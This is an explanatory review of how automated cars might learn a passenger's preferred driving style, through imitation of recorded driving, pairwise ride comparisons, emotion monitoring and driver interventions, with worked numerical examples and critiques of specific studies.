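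The choice of measurements matters too. In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) had 50 people drive four one-kilometre routes in a simulator, repeating two eight times and two twice. They described each person's style using the ten measurements that varied most between drivers. Those measurements help tell drivers apart, but passengers may care about something that hardly varies. If all drivers brake about equally hard, and harder than passengers like, the ten might not include a measure of braking.

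On their similarity score, which has a maximum of 1, repeated drives by the same person scored 0.94 on average, and drives by different people scored 0.68. A generic automated car scored 0.665 against each driver, and fine-tuning it on that person's driving raised the score to 0.680. The improvement was statistically significant and held for most drivers, but the personalised car still resembled its driver only about as much as another driver would.

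Even so, when 50 participants compared the personalised car with the generic one, 76% preferred the personalised car on one route and 72% on another. They may have preferred it for driving better rather than for resembling them. Fine-tuning also raised the car's general driving score from 58 to 70, and the change in similarity seems too small to explain such a strong preference. Dong and colleagues also didn't offer a gentler version of the personalised car. In MAVERIC, which did, more than a quarter of participants preferred the gentler version to the copy of their own driving.

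### The case for imitation

Recordings are easy to collect in large numbers because the owner only has to drive. Dong and colleagues sampled 55 hours of driving ten times a second, or about 40,000 moments per person. Neighbouring moments are nearly identical, so the recordings contain far less information than that number suggests, but it would still take a great many questions to learn as much. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from comparisons alone very inefficient, because each answer shows only which of two options is better. They also point out that good demonstrations can be hard to get.

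Stanford AI Lab points out that people who couldn't write down a reward function can still demonstrate driving to a computer. Gammelli and colleagues add that demonstrations can be safer than letting a robot learn by trial and error, which matters a good deal on a public road.

Recordings also show how a person adapts to circumstances, such as slowing down for a blind bend or leaving more room behind a motorcycle. A questionnaire that covered all of this would be very long. People may want the car to adapt as they do, even if they want a gentler ride overall. A car that copied the drivers in Delmas and colleagues' survey would have driven about 3 km/h faster than they wanted on average, but would have slowed down for rain by almost exactly the amount they wanted.

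The same survey suggests that copying can be better than treating everyone alike. Even without correcting for the average gap, a car that copied the speed each person said they would drive on a clear highway would typically have missed the speed they preferred as a passenger by 10 to 11 km/h, compared with 12 km/h for a car that used one speed for everyone.

Finally, a familiar style may be easier to predict. A passenger who would brake at a certain point is ready for the car to brake there, which might make up for some of the anticipation people lose when they hand over control. This could help even people who can't recognise a replay of their own driving, since they may still expect the braking. Researchers could test this by asking passengers to press a button when they think the car is about to brake, then comparing their timing in a copy of their own driving with their timing in an equally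 smooth copy of someone else's.

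## What can a car learn by asking passengers to compare rides?

A woman who drives at 130 km/h might want an automated car to do 125. Asking her to try two rides and say which she prefers could reveal this, because her answer depends on what she likes when the car is driving. Recordings of her own driving would not, however many there were. Researchers have been developing this kind of preference elicitation for automated driving since at least 2017. It works well with simulated passengers, but researchers have hardly tested whether real people enjoy riding in the resulting car.

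### From one choice to a better guess

The car shows a passenger two rides, records which one she picks, updates its estimate of her reward function, and uses the new estimate to decide which two rides to show next. To learn from a choice, it needs a formula for how likely that choice was. Most systems use

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

where R(A) and R(B) are the passenger's rewards for the two rides. This is the exponential model that engineers use for recorded driving, applied to only two options. If the rides are equally good, she picks each half the time. If A is better by one unit of reward, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by three units, 95%. So the formula expects most mistakes when the rides are about equally good.

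Suppose the car is considering only two possibilities, that she wants to travel at 125 km/h or that she wants 130, and starts out thinking they are equally likely. Her reward for a ride is −0.02 × (speed − preferred speed)². The car offers her one ride at 122 km/h and another at 132:

| | Reward at 122 km/h | Reward at 132 km/h | Chance that she picks 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she prefers 125 | −0.18 | −0.98 | 69% |
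| If she prefers 130 | −1.28 | −0.08 | 23% |

She picks 122. The car multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the chance of that answer and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

(0.5 × 0.69) / (0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.23) ≈ 0.75

The estimated probability that she prefers 125 is now 75%. If the car repeated the test and she picked the slower ride again, the estimate would rise to 90%.

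Some pairs of rides are much more useful than others. Rides at 90 and 100 km/h would teach the car almost nothing, because she would pick 100 whichever speed she prefers. Rides at 124 and 126 are so similar that picking the slower one would raise the probability only to 55%. With rides at 118 and 137, the same choice would raise it to 87%, but both rides are at least 7 km/h away from either speed she might want. So the most informative comparisons may require a passenger to sit through rides she doesn't like.

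### How Sadigh and colleagues chose the questions

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues applied this approach to driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), a dissertation that includes the same work, Sadigh gives the preference gap as a reason for the approach, because users can show a car "how they drive, not how they want the car to drive".

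Their reward function had five features: closeness to the edge of the road, staying in the lane, speed, pointing along the road, and closeness to another car. The program started by treating every combination of weights on these features, up to a fixed overall size, as equally likely. For each question, it designed two drives from scratch, with the same starting situation and the same behavior from the other car.

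The program chose the pair for which even the less informative answer would rule out as much as possible. In practice, this is the pair whose answer it can least predict. Choosing the best question one at a time can rule out less than planning the whole series, but Sadigh proved that the loss is limited. The program needs at most about three times as many questions to rule out 95% as much as the best possible series. The proof doesn't account for errors in the program's calculations, which rely on random samples and on a search that may miss the best pair.

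In simulation, an ideal user answered according to hidden weights, and the program's estimate came close to those weights after 200 questions. The program learned significantly faster than either a version that picked situations at random or one that chose questions from a ready-made list.

An answer can also be hard to predict because the two rides are nearly the same. In the motorway example, the car predicts a 46% chance that the woman will pick the slower ride when it offers 122 and 132, and a 45% chance when it offers 124 and 126. The two choices are almost equally unpredictable, but the first teaches the car far more. Sadigh's program used a simplified formula that gives no credit to identical rides, which should reduce this problem. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) warns that a robot that chooses questions based only on its own uncertainty may ask very difficult ones. It proposes weighing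 what the robot would learn from a correct answer against the person's ability to give one.

Sadigh and colleagues also tried the method on people, who answered ten questions each. The participants then rated drives based on the weights the program had learned for them higher than drives based on altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so Sadigh concluded that the study didn't yet show that people could use the method to personalise a car.

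The participants may have wanted much the same thing. Or ten answers may have been too few to move the program far from the reasonable driving style it started with for everyone. Sadigh suspected that the features and the simulator were too limited.

### Asking why

A passenger's choice between two rides doesn't show what she liked about the one she picked. Suppose ride A is one unit slower than ride B and leaves one unit more room. One passenger gives slowness a weight of 2 and room a weight of 1, while another gives slowness 1 and room 2. Ride A is three units better for both, so each picks it 95% of the time, and we can't infer from a passenger's choice which weights she has.

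Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a second question about which feature was most responsible for the choice. They assumed that people usually name the feature that made the biggest difference to their reward:

P(naming a feature) = exp(weight × difference) / sum of the same term for all features

In the example, the passenger who cares more about room would answer "room" with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 73%, and the other passenger would give that answer 27% of the time. If the car started with a 50% probability for each passenger, the answer "room" would raise the probability that it was driving the first passenger to 73%.

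The researchers tested this with seven features and a pool of 7,000 questions. With simulated users, the program learned the true weights faster when it also asked about features, even if the users made mistakes.

A small pilot study also estimated how reliably real people choose between rides. The choice formula multiplies the difference in reward between two rides by a number that is higher for people who choose more consistently. This number averaged 1.6 when people only compared rides and 5.65 when they also answered questions about features. If one ride is better by half a unit of reward, people would pick it 69% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second. This doesn't prove that answering questions about features makes people choose more reliably, because the program that asked those questions also selected pairs of rides that differed in only a few ways, and those pairs may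 have been easier to compare.

In the main study, ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with follow-up questions. The program learned a separate reward function from each set. In ten new situations, the students saw a drive based on each function and chose the drive from the follow-up set 74% of the time. They also rated it higher for matching what they wanted.

Asking people why they made a choice therefore seems worthwhile, but the comparison favoured the method that asked why, because it collected up to twice as many answers from each student. The experiment also compared only two ways of asking. It did not include a car trained on each student's own driving, so we can't tell from it whether asking is better than copying.

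People have to understand the features for this to work, and sometimes they can't say which one mattered. In one simulation, the probability the program assigned to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8 when users could skip the follow-up question if they weren't sure.

### Preferences that change during a drive

Someone might let another car merge, get stuck behind it, and then want to overtake. A program that assumes fixed preferences would treat the second choice as a mistake. In the 2019 dissertation, Basu tried to learn such changes in preference by modeling each passenger with two reward functions and a rule for switching between them.

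Each question began with a short clip to set the mood. The passenger then compared two ways the drive could continue, picked one, and compared two ways that ride could continue. The answers thus showed how one event affected the next choice. This design made the learning problem much harder, and simulations ran for 600 to 2,000 questions.

Ten people took part in the user study. The program began with a general model, built from 50 of these linked questions, and then adjusted it for each person. Participants rated the learned styles above altered and random ones, but the two styles learned for each person were nearly the same, with average rewards that differed by 6 to 12%. Participants' preference between the two didn't clearly depend on what had just happened in the drive.

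As in Sadigh's study, people mostly agreed. They wanted the car to travel fast and keep away from other vehicles, but differed more on how closely it should follow its lane. Basu thought that legal driving left little room for differences, and that the study failed to capture the emotions that make people change their minds. Being cut off by a simulated car on a screen probably doesn't annoy people much. In the dissertation, Basu calls for more realistic simulators that can bring out people's true preferences.

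### Using emotions instead of answers

A car could avoid asking questions by monitoring how its passenger feels. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed such a system in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, assuming that the car can measure the passenger's emotion from moment to moment. When comparing two drives, the system records the one with the higher average emotion score as the passenger's preference. It then updates its weights with the same choice formula as before.

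With this approach, passengers don't have to remember and compare whole trips, and the car learns from their reactions while they are being driven. But emotions can have causes other than the driving. If a passenger gets bad news on the phone during a gentle drive, the system might infer that she dislikes gentle driving.

Mo and colleagues tested the system only on simulated passengers, whose emotions followed formulas. There were three passengers. Alice cared only about speed. Bob liked speed but disliked acceleration and motion sickness. Zoey liked speed until she had noticeable motion sickness symptoms, then became extremely unhappy. Each had three versions that differed in how easily they got sick, for nine cases in total.

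The car drove on a simulated three-lane highway with 18 other vehicles. In each case, it learned from 256 drives of up to a minute each, and the researchers then compared its driving on four test drives before and after learning. The average emotion score improved in seven of the nine cases. In two of Alice's three cases, only one of the four test drives improved, but by enough to raise the average.

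The largest failure was with the version of Zoey who got sick most easily. On one test drive, her symptoms exceeded her limit for about eight seconds, and her average score over the four drives fell from 0.75 to −33. The researchers had deliberately made her reaction extreme. A weighted sum always allows a little more sickness in return for enough speed, so it can't represent a passenger with a firm limit.

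The system also had trouble working out why passengers liked a drive. Bob's emotions followed the same formula in all three cases, but the system learned very different weights:

| How easily Bob gets sick | Weight on speed | Weight on motion sickness | Weight on acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not very | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| Moderately | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Very | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.42 |

When Bob got sick very easily, the system put almost no weight on motion sickness. Strong acceleration causes sickness, so the two tend to rise together, and different combinations of weights can explain the same preferences. The learned weights also couldn't match Bob's formula exactly, because the car measured speed, acceleration and sickness differently. Mo and colleagues note that the weights describe what helps predict his choices and shouldn't be read as what he cares about.

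A car can learn the wrong weights and still give a good ride. The version of Bob who got sick most easily was slightly happier after the car had learned them. But the wrong weights could cause problems when circumstances change. If Bob took a travel-sickness pill, he might be happy with a brisker ride, but a car that had put the weight on acceleration would still drive gently. The system also didn't need all three features to please its passengers. The system without acceleration and the system without motion sickness each did best in four of the nine cases, and the full system did best in one.

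### What a choice can't show

Inverse reinforcement learning also struggles when features are correlated, but comparisons may make the problem easier to fix. Researchers can design two rides that differ only in acceleration instead of waiting for a driver to produce such a pair. Mo and colleagues compared whole drives that happened to occur, so they lost this advantage.

A car can't learn whether passengers care about a feature that its engineers left out of the reward function. If passengers dislike steering wobble and that feature is missing, their choices will look random, or the car will attribute them to something else. Katz, Maleki and colleagues tried to solve this in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) by letting a neural network learn an additional feature from people's comparisons, which improved the program's predictions in a driving task. But nobody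 can name the learned feature, so it's hard to ask passengers whether it was the reason for their choice.

Choosing a ride also doesn't mean liking it. The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so a passenger who finds both rides frightening gives the same kind of answer as one who would be happy with either. The woman who picks 122 over 132 might still prefer 110 to both. A car could predict this and offer her a ride she has never tried, but only if its model of her preferences held beyond the rides she compared. The replay experiments didn't allow this because their rides were fixed. Asking her to rate the ride she chose as well would show whether she liked it.

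### How many questions would it take?

Asking a passenger which of two rides they prefer can at best halve the number of possible driving styles. If a car has three settings with ten levels each, there are 1,000 possible styles, and finding the right one takes at least ten answers, all of them correct. If passengers pick the wrong ride one time in five, the minimum rises to about 36 answers. With two 30-second rides per question, that's 36 minutes of riding, and any real method would take longer. Six settings would double the minimum number of questions.

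A single scale from defensive to aggressive would need far fewer comparisons, but it would leave out things that passengers care about. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) points out that two people who both want an "aggressive" car may disagree about following distance, acceleration and how often to change lanes.

In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) used comparisons between rides to tune the program that plans a car's path. Their method estimates how much the passenger would like each combination of settings. It assumes that similar settings are about equally good, rather than that reward is a weighted sum. They found that tuning more than three settings took an impractical number of test drives, and they worried that passengers would be very uncomfortable while the car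 tried out bad styles. Starting the search from what human drivers do reduced both the number of trials and the number of unsuitable rides, but they tested this only in simulation.

Calculating a good question also takes time. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes methods that prepare several questions at once, so people don't have to wait between them. But these methods can't use the answers to earlier questions in a batch to choose the later ones.

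These demands are the main practical argument for learning from recordings, which accumulate while the owner drives normally. But the 36 minutes don't have to come all at once. A car could vary its style slightly during ordinary trips and ask one question at the end of each, although the passenger would then be comparing rides in different traffic, perhaps from memory.

### Clips and first impressions

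The people in Sadigh's and Basu's studies judged short simulated drives on a screen, so they couldn't feel the car brake or get carsick. The students in Basu's study also rated how much they would like to ride in the car, though they had never ridden in it.

Comparing clips on a screen could introduce the same kind of error that makes recordings unreliable. Suppose the woman who wants 125 km/h as a passenger chooses between clips as if she wanted 128, because speed looks less alarming on a screen. More clips would strengthen the car's estimate of 128, just as more recordings strengthen its estimate of 130. The clips would still be more accurate than the recordings in this case, but nobody knows how large the error usually is. The wording of the question might also matter, since Horswill and McKenna's participants chose higher speeds when they imagined being the driver. Researchers could measure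 the error by having the same people compare the same pairs of rides first on a screen and then in a car.

Choices also depend on how much people trust the car. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed one group of participants a video of a simulated car overtaking safely and obeying the law. A second group saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one drive was faster and the other left more margin for error.

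After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the safer drives more often than those who had seen good driving (p = .015). The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would prefer safe driving more strongly about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers had told participants that their choices would help improve the car, so some may have chosen what seemed safest for teaching a car that drove badly, rather than the ride they would enjoy.

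Still, this suggests that a nervous passenger's first choices may be more cautious than their later ones, and a car that gave equal weight to every answer would be slow to adapt. Suppose the woman wants 125 km/h in her first week and picks the slower ride in seven of ten choices between 122 and 132. The car would calculate a 99% probability that she prefers 125. If she then got used to the car and wanted 130, it would typically need about 11 more answers to rate the two speeds as equally likely. It could adapt faster by giving less weight to old answers. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people how the car really drives before asking them anything, which should at least prevent choices based on a false impression.

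Self-image could also affect choices. A man who thinks of himself as a patient driver may pick the gentler ride because it seems like the right answer, especially with a researcher watching. This is a problem only if he doesn't enjoy that ride later. Researchers would have to check whether people keep using the style they chose after they are no longer being asked to compare rides.

### Few people have ridden in the result

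No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have put real passengers in a car that had learned its driving style from their own comparisons. Theiner and colleagues used simulations, and Mo and colleagues left experiments with people to future work. Dandekar and colleagues studied people's choices but didn't use those choices to build a car.

Most recent studies of personalised driving with real participants started from recorded driving. In *Drive My Way*, evaluators judged drives they hadn't ridden in. Dong and colleagues tried a version of their system that used preference learning, but scored it by how closely it resembled each person's own driving.

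*MAVERIC* is closer to what researchers need, because its 24 participants rode in their personalised cars in a moving simulator. But those cars were trained on the participants' driving rather than on their comparisons of rides. Researchers could use the same simulator to compare the two approaches directly. Each person would drive, then spend the same length of time as a passenger comparing pairs of rides. Some weeks later, they would ride in one car trained on their driving and another trained on their choices, without knowing which was which.

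## Can a person's own driving still be a useful starting point?

Engineers can start from recordings of the owner's driving, or from a factory setting, and then correct the result by asking the owner questions. In simulations this greatly reduces the number of questions needed, but it can backfire if the car gives the recordings too much weight. Teams at Porsche and Renault have also tested cars that learn from a driver's overrides, which takes no extra effort from the driver.

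### Subtracting the average gap

The cheapest correction is to find out how much slower people want to be driven on average and subtract that from everyone's own speed. Delmas and colleagues' survey of 103 drivers contains the numbers to test this. For a clear highway with few vehicles, the difference between the speed people wanted from the car and the speed they would drive had a standard deviation of 10.31 km/h and a *t*-statistic of −2.59. A *t*-statistic is the mean divided by its standard error, so the mean difference was

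−2.59 × 10.31 / √103 ≈ −2.6 km/h.

A car that drove at each person's own speed would miss what they wanted partly because of this average gap and partly because people differ. The typical (root-mean-square) error combines the two:

√(10.3² + 2.6²) ≈ 10.6 km/h

Subtracting 2.6 km/h for everyone removes only the average gap, which leaves an error of 10.3 km/h. That is an improvement of 3%. The same calculation for other conditions gives somewhat better results:

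| | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Typical error of a copy | Typical error after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear, few vehicles | −2.6 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Highway, rain, many vehicles | −4.1 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Secondary road, clear, few vehicles | −2.2 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Downtown, clear, few vehicles | −3.2 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

The correction works best downtown, where it reduces the error by 16%, because people there differed less in what they wanted. It would help little on the quiet highway. If the differences there followed a bell curve, subtracting 2.6 km/h would bring the car closer to what 55% of people wanted but further from what the other 45% wanted. A single correction would have had the same problem in MAVERIC, where some participants preferred a more cautious version of their own driving and others a more aggressive one.

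Accounting for how much each person trusts automated cars would help only a little. Some of the remaining variation must be noise in the answers. The rest reflects individual differences, so the car has to learn it from each person.

### Recordings first, questions second

Palan and colleagues designed a system called DemPref that learns from both recorded demonstrations and comparisons. It starts by treating every combination of reward weights as equally likely, then uses each demonstration to raise the probability of the weights under which that demonstration would score well. This gives a rough estimate of the weights, which the system refines by asking the person to compare rides and updating the probabilities with the usual choice formula.

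In a simple driving simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions gave results as accurate as 30 questions alone. For a simulated robot arm, one demonstration cut the number of questions needed from 20 to 10.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proved that collecting demonstrations before asking questions is at least as good as the reverse order. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but a system that already has it can choose better questions. In their method, the system also assigns each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and stops asking when even the best remaining question's penalty would exceed the value of the information expected from it.

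Fifteen people tried DemPref on a real robot arm, which had to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained the arm once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. They thought the method with questions produced a better robot and preferred to use it (p = .02 for both). But many had struggled to steer the arm by keyboard, so their demonstrations were poor. If that was the main problem, adding questions should help less with cars, which people are much better at controlling.

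The simulations have a more serious limitation. The researchers generated the demonstrations by maximising the same reward function that the simulated people used to answer questions, so these people drove exactly the way they wanted to be driven. The saving of 20 questions therefore applies to someone with no preference gap.

For real people, the saving could be much smaller. In Delmas and colleagues' survey, knowing how fast someone said they would drive on a quiet highway reduced the typical error in predicting their preferred speed by only about 14%. One answer to an ideal comparison would help far more, because it would halve the range of speeds the person might want. However, recordings of a person's driving cover many habits at once, and they may predict some preferences better, such as how much the person wants the car to slow down for rain.

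### When the recordings point the wrong way

Recordings can also make the questions less effective. Take the woman who drives at 130 km/h but wants a car to do 125, and suppose the car considers only those two speeds. If it treats her driving as evidence of what she wants, each recording at 130 multiplies the odds in favour of 130 by about 1.28. The car then asks her to compare rides at 122 and 132 km/h, and her answers slowly push the odds back:

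| Recordings | Odds in favour of 130 | Typical number of answers needed to make the odds even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 to 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 72 billion to 1 | 53 |

So a car that had recorded her driving for a few months would give almost no weight to what she told it. Palan and colleagues saw a mild form of this with the simulated robot arm, for which good demonstrations were hard to produce. Starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one, but better results than starting with none.

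One remedy is to give recordings less weight. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues multiplied the reward by 0.02 when learning from demonstrations. With that setting, 100 recordings would count as two, and one answer from the woman would typically cancel them. But a car can easily collect 5,000 recordings, which would count as 100 and bring the problem back.

A better remedy is to include the preference gap in the model. Based on the highway figures, the car could start with an estimate of 130 − 2.6 = 127.4 km/h and an uncertainty of 10.3 km/h, which no number of recordings would reduce. Speeds of 125 and 130 km/h would then be about equally likely, so her first answer would already affect the estimate. These figures come from a survey about imagined drives, so a carmaker would need to measure the gap properly.

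Even a rough measurement would probably help. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that tiny errors in the assumed model of a person can, in the worst case, cause large errors in the inferred reward. Under some further assumptions, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In the paper's experiments, the inferred reward consistently improved as the model came closer to how people behaved.

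Palan and colleagues also tested a way to let people reject their own demonstration. The system shows the demonstration alongside two new options and asks the person to rank all three. Their top choice stays for the next round. In the driving simulation, this helped most when the demonstration was poor, in which case 10 questions with this method worked as well as many more than 25 without it. In a real car, a passenger could rank a smooth copy of their own driving against two alternatives, and the copy would drop out as soon as they preferred one of the others. This would also reveal any difference between how people drive and how they want to be driven, because they would be judging their own driving as passengers.

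### Porsche's experiment with interventions

People already correct their cars without being asked, by pressing a pedal or changing the set speed. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, published in February 2026, Schwager and colleagues, most of them at Porsche, tested whether a car could learn from these corrections.

The researchers used a level 1 system that controls only the speed. It uses map data to slow down for bends and never plans a speed above the limit. Drivers can override it with the accelerator, switch it off with the brake, or adjust the set speed, but it doesn't store their corrections. In an earlier study of the same system on real roads, most interventions reflected drivers' preferences rather than traffic, and drivers who intervened more were less satisfied. Drivers also tended to intervene at particular places,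 such as a few of the bends on their commute, so the researchers made the new version learn a separate speed for each place on a route.

After each drive, the program turns every pedal intervention into a new speed plan:

1. It stretches the intervention backwards, because people react late. The end stays where it was, and the start moves earlier by half the length of the intervention, up to a limit of three seconds. Near sharp bends it moves less.
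2. It removes the jump in speed that this creates at the new starting point. It raises or lowers the driver's speed there to match and fades out the adjustment by the end.
3. It averages the result with the car's own plan, because people tend to overreact.
4. It smooths the new plan.

Suppose the car is slowing down to reach 80 km/h at a sign 500 metres ahead. The driver thinks it is slowing too early and presses the accelerator from the 400-metre point until the sign:

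| Part of the intervention | Where it happened | Driver's speed | Position after stretching | Speed after removing the jump | Car's old plan there | New plan before smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 m | 88 km/h | 350 m | 92 km/h | 92 km/h | 92 km/h |
| Middle | 450 m | 92 km/h | 425 m | 94 km/h | 86 km/h | 90 km/h |
| End | 500 m | 90 km/h | 500 m | 90 km/h | 80 km/h | 85 km/h |

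On the next drive, the car slows down later, as the driver wanted. It also passes the sign 5 km/h above the limit.

By contrast, the program copies changes to the set speed exactly. If a driver makes one shortly after a new speed limit begins, the program applies it to the whole stretch of road with that limit.

### Did drivers like the result?

Schwager and colleagues had 43 regular users of driver assistance drive a winding 4.5-kilometre rural road in a moving simulator. Each drive took about three and a half minutes. After two practice drives, each person used the original system for two drives, intervening as they liked, and then rode once without intervening. They did the same with the learning version, which had already learned from their last interventions with the original system. The researchers didn't explain how the versions differed, but did say the systems would adjust to drivers'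 preferences in some way.

| | Original system | Learning version |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds (out of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of time with any intervention | 55% | 23% |
| Share of time with a pedal intervention | 22% | 12% |
| Share of time with a set-speed intervention | 40% | 12% |

All these differences were statistically significant. Forty people preferred the learning version's speeds and three preferred the original's. For general satisfaction, 34 rated the learning version higher, six rated it lower and three rated the two equally.

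This is better evidence than a similarity score, because people rode in the result and said whether they liked it. But everyone used the learning version second, when they knew the road and the simulator better. The researchers had little choice about the order, because the learning version needed interventions to learn from. They could, however, have added a control group that used the original system twice.

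The fall in set-speed interventions is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. The researchers counted all the time an adjustment was active for the original system, but only new adjustments for the learning version, because it had remembered the old ones. A car that simply remembered each setting would also have done well on this measure. Pedal interventions nearly halved, which is more convincing evidence that the speed plans had improved.

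The experiment didn't include a car trained on people's manual driving, so it shows that learning from interventions works better than not learning at all, but not that it works better than copying how people drive. The program also learned one short road that people drove repeatedly, so it would help on a commute but not on the first trip to a new town.

The most common complaint was that the car gave no explanation for its behavior. It might drive faster than the speed on its display because of something the driver had done on an earlier drive. For this reason, several people rated the original system higher overall, even though they preferred the learning version's speeds.

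The program also learned from accidental interventions, and drivers found it irritating to undo them. Corrections take effect slowly because of the averaging step. If someone accidentally drives 20 km/h faster than they wanted, the car adds 10 km/h to its plan. If they then drive at exactly the right speed, the plan is still 5 km/h too fast after one correction and 2.5 km/h too fast after two. Schwager and colleagues suggest that a real car should first classify the reason for each intervention and learn only from those that a driver repeats over several drives.

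### What does an intervention reveal?

When a passenger intervenes by pressing a pedal, the timing is evidence of when they disliked the ride, and the choice of pedal shows whether they wanted more speed or less. But they are then driving again, so the speed they choose partly reflects how they drive themselves rather than how they want to be driven.

Averaging can reduce this problem if the car keeps learning. Suppose the car does 120 km/h, and the woman who wants 125 presses the accelerator and settles at her usual 130. The program averages 120 and 130, so the next ride is at 125 and she leaves the pedals alone. Another woman who drives at 130 and also wants 130 as a passenger would press the accelerator again, and the car would move up to 127.5. The program can distinguish the two women by whether they intervene a second time, which it couldn't do from recordings of their manual driving.

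This works only if people intervene whenever they are dissatisfied. The first woman might put up with 122 km/h because pressing the pedal is a nuisance, and the car would then get no signal that she wanted 125. Dow and colleagues' passengers may have done the same on the test track.

In *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (2026), Xu, Adouane and colleagues at Renault and the Université de Technologie de Compiègne use interventions in a way that doesn't guard against this problem. They recorded one experienced driver on a French motorway and identified 223 overtaking manoeuvres. On one trip, cruise control set the speed and the driver wasn't allowed to override it. On another, the driver drove manually, and on a third, the driver could press the accelerator whenever the car was too slow. The researchers trained their program on the 140 manoeuvres in which the driver had either driven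 manually or overridden the car.

Xu and colleagues left out every manoeuvre in which the driver could have intervened but didn't, because they regard only pedal presses as reliable evidence of what the driver wants. This discards the evidence that the driver was sometimes content with gentler acceleration. Suppose someone accepts 0.5 m/s² in six overtakes out of ten and presses the pedal to reach 1 m/s² in the other four. A program trained on only those four would estimate the driver's preference as 1 m/s². Xu and colleagues' program accounts for the situation before each manoeuvre, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, which may reduce the error. But an accelerator press can only show a wish for more speed, and manual driving can't show that someone wants a gentler ride as a passenger. The design can therefore hardly detect when people want to be driven more defensively than they drive.

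Many takeovers have nothing to do with driving style. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with level 2 assistance. They removed cases in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and some unclear cases, which left 6,206, or 38%. A car that learned from all 16,446 would learn more about where its drivers were going than about their driving style.

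Their data also show why a car shouldn't copy what happens right after an intervention. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five before. When drivers braked, the time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, on average. These drivers presumably wanted more room, but their braking took time to have an effect. A program that treated those seconds as a demonstration would learn to drive closer to other cars.

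People's own driving may still help predict when they will object. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to the seconds after drivers took over, then applied it to the car's approach before each takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing in faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the model predicted a human driver would. The model described drivers in general, so it doesn't show that each person compares the car with their own habits. But the result suggests that a car could use its owner's recorded driving as a threshold, and brake earlier whenever its approach is more aggressive than the owner's would be.

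### Choosing from a menu

Carmakers can also let people choose a style themselves. Tesla sells a level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, changes lanes and controls the speed. In Europe, Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, describes five profiles:

| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
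| Sloth | At or below the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, adjusted to the traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes |

Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (January 2026) reported that the car starts in Sloth, a cautious default. The car then remembers the driver's last choice. Starting cautiously makes sense if new owners don't yet trust the car, since the least trusting people in Delmas and colleagues' survey wanted the largest reduction in speed.

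Tesla drivers used to be able to set how far above the speed limit the car could go. An older edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes this setting alongside only three profiles, Chill, Standard and Hurry. Tesla removed the maximum speed setting in version 14, released in 2025. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, many owners want it back. Some find Standard too fast, others find that even Mad Max sometimes drives below the limit, and the profiles can change considerably between software updates. Some owners say they often switch the system off because of its speed.

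Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has called a user-set maximum speed an "anti pattern", meaning a design that seems helpful but causes trouble. He said Tesla was instead working to make the system fit each driver's preferences. The policy may differ between countries. *特斯拉辅助驾驶FSD推送，五种驾驶风格随心切换* (王工拆车, 2026), a Chinese motoring video from December, shows a version of the system with five profiles and a scroll wheel for adjusting the maximum speed.

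The owners' complaint fits Itkonen and colleagues' finding that a single scale leaves out much of how drivers differ. Tesla's profiles combine speed and lane changes in one scale, so someone who wants to go fast but rarely change lanes has no obvious profile to choose. The manual also doesn't mention braking or following distance in its descriptions of the profiles, so a passenger who wants to stay farther behind the vehicle ahead, as Shah and colleagues' participants did, can't tell from the descriptions which one to pick.

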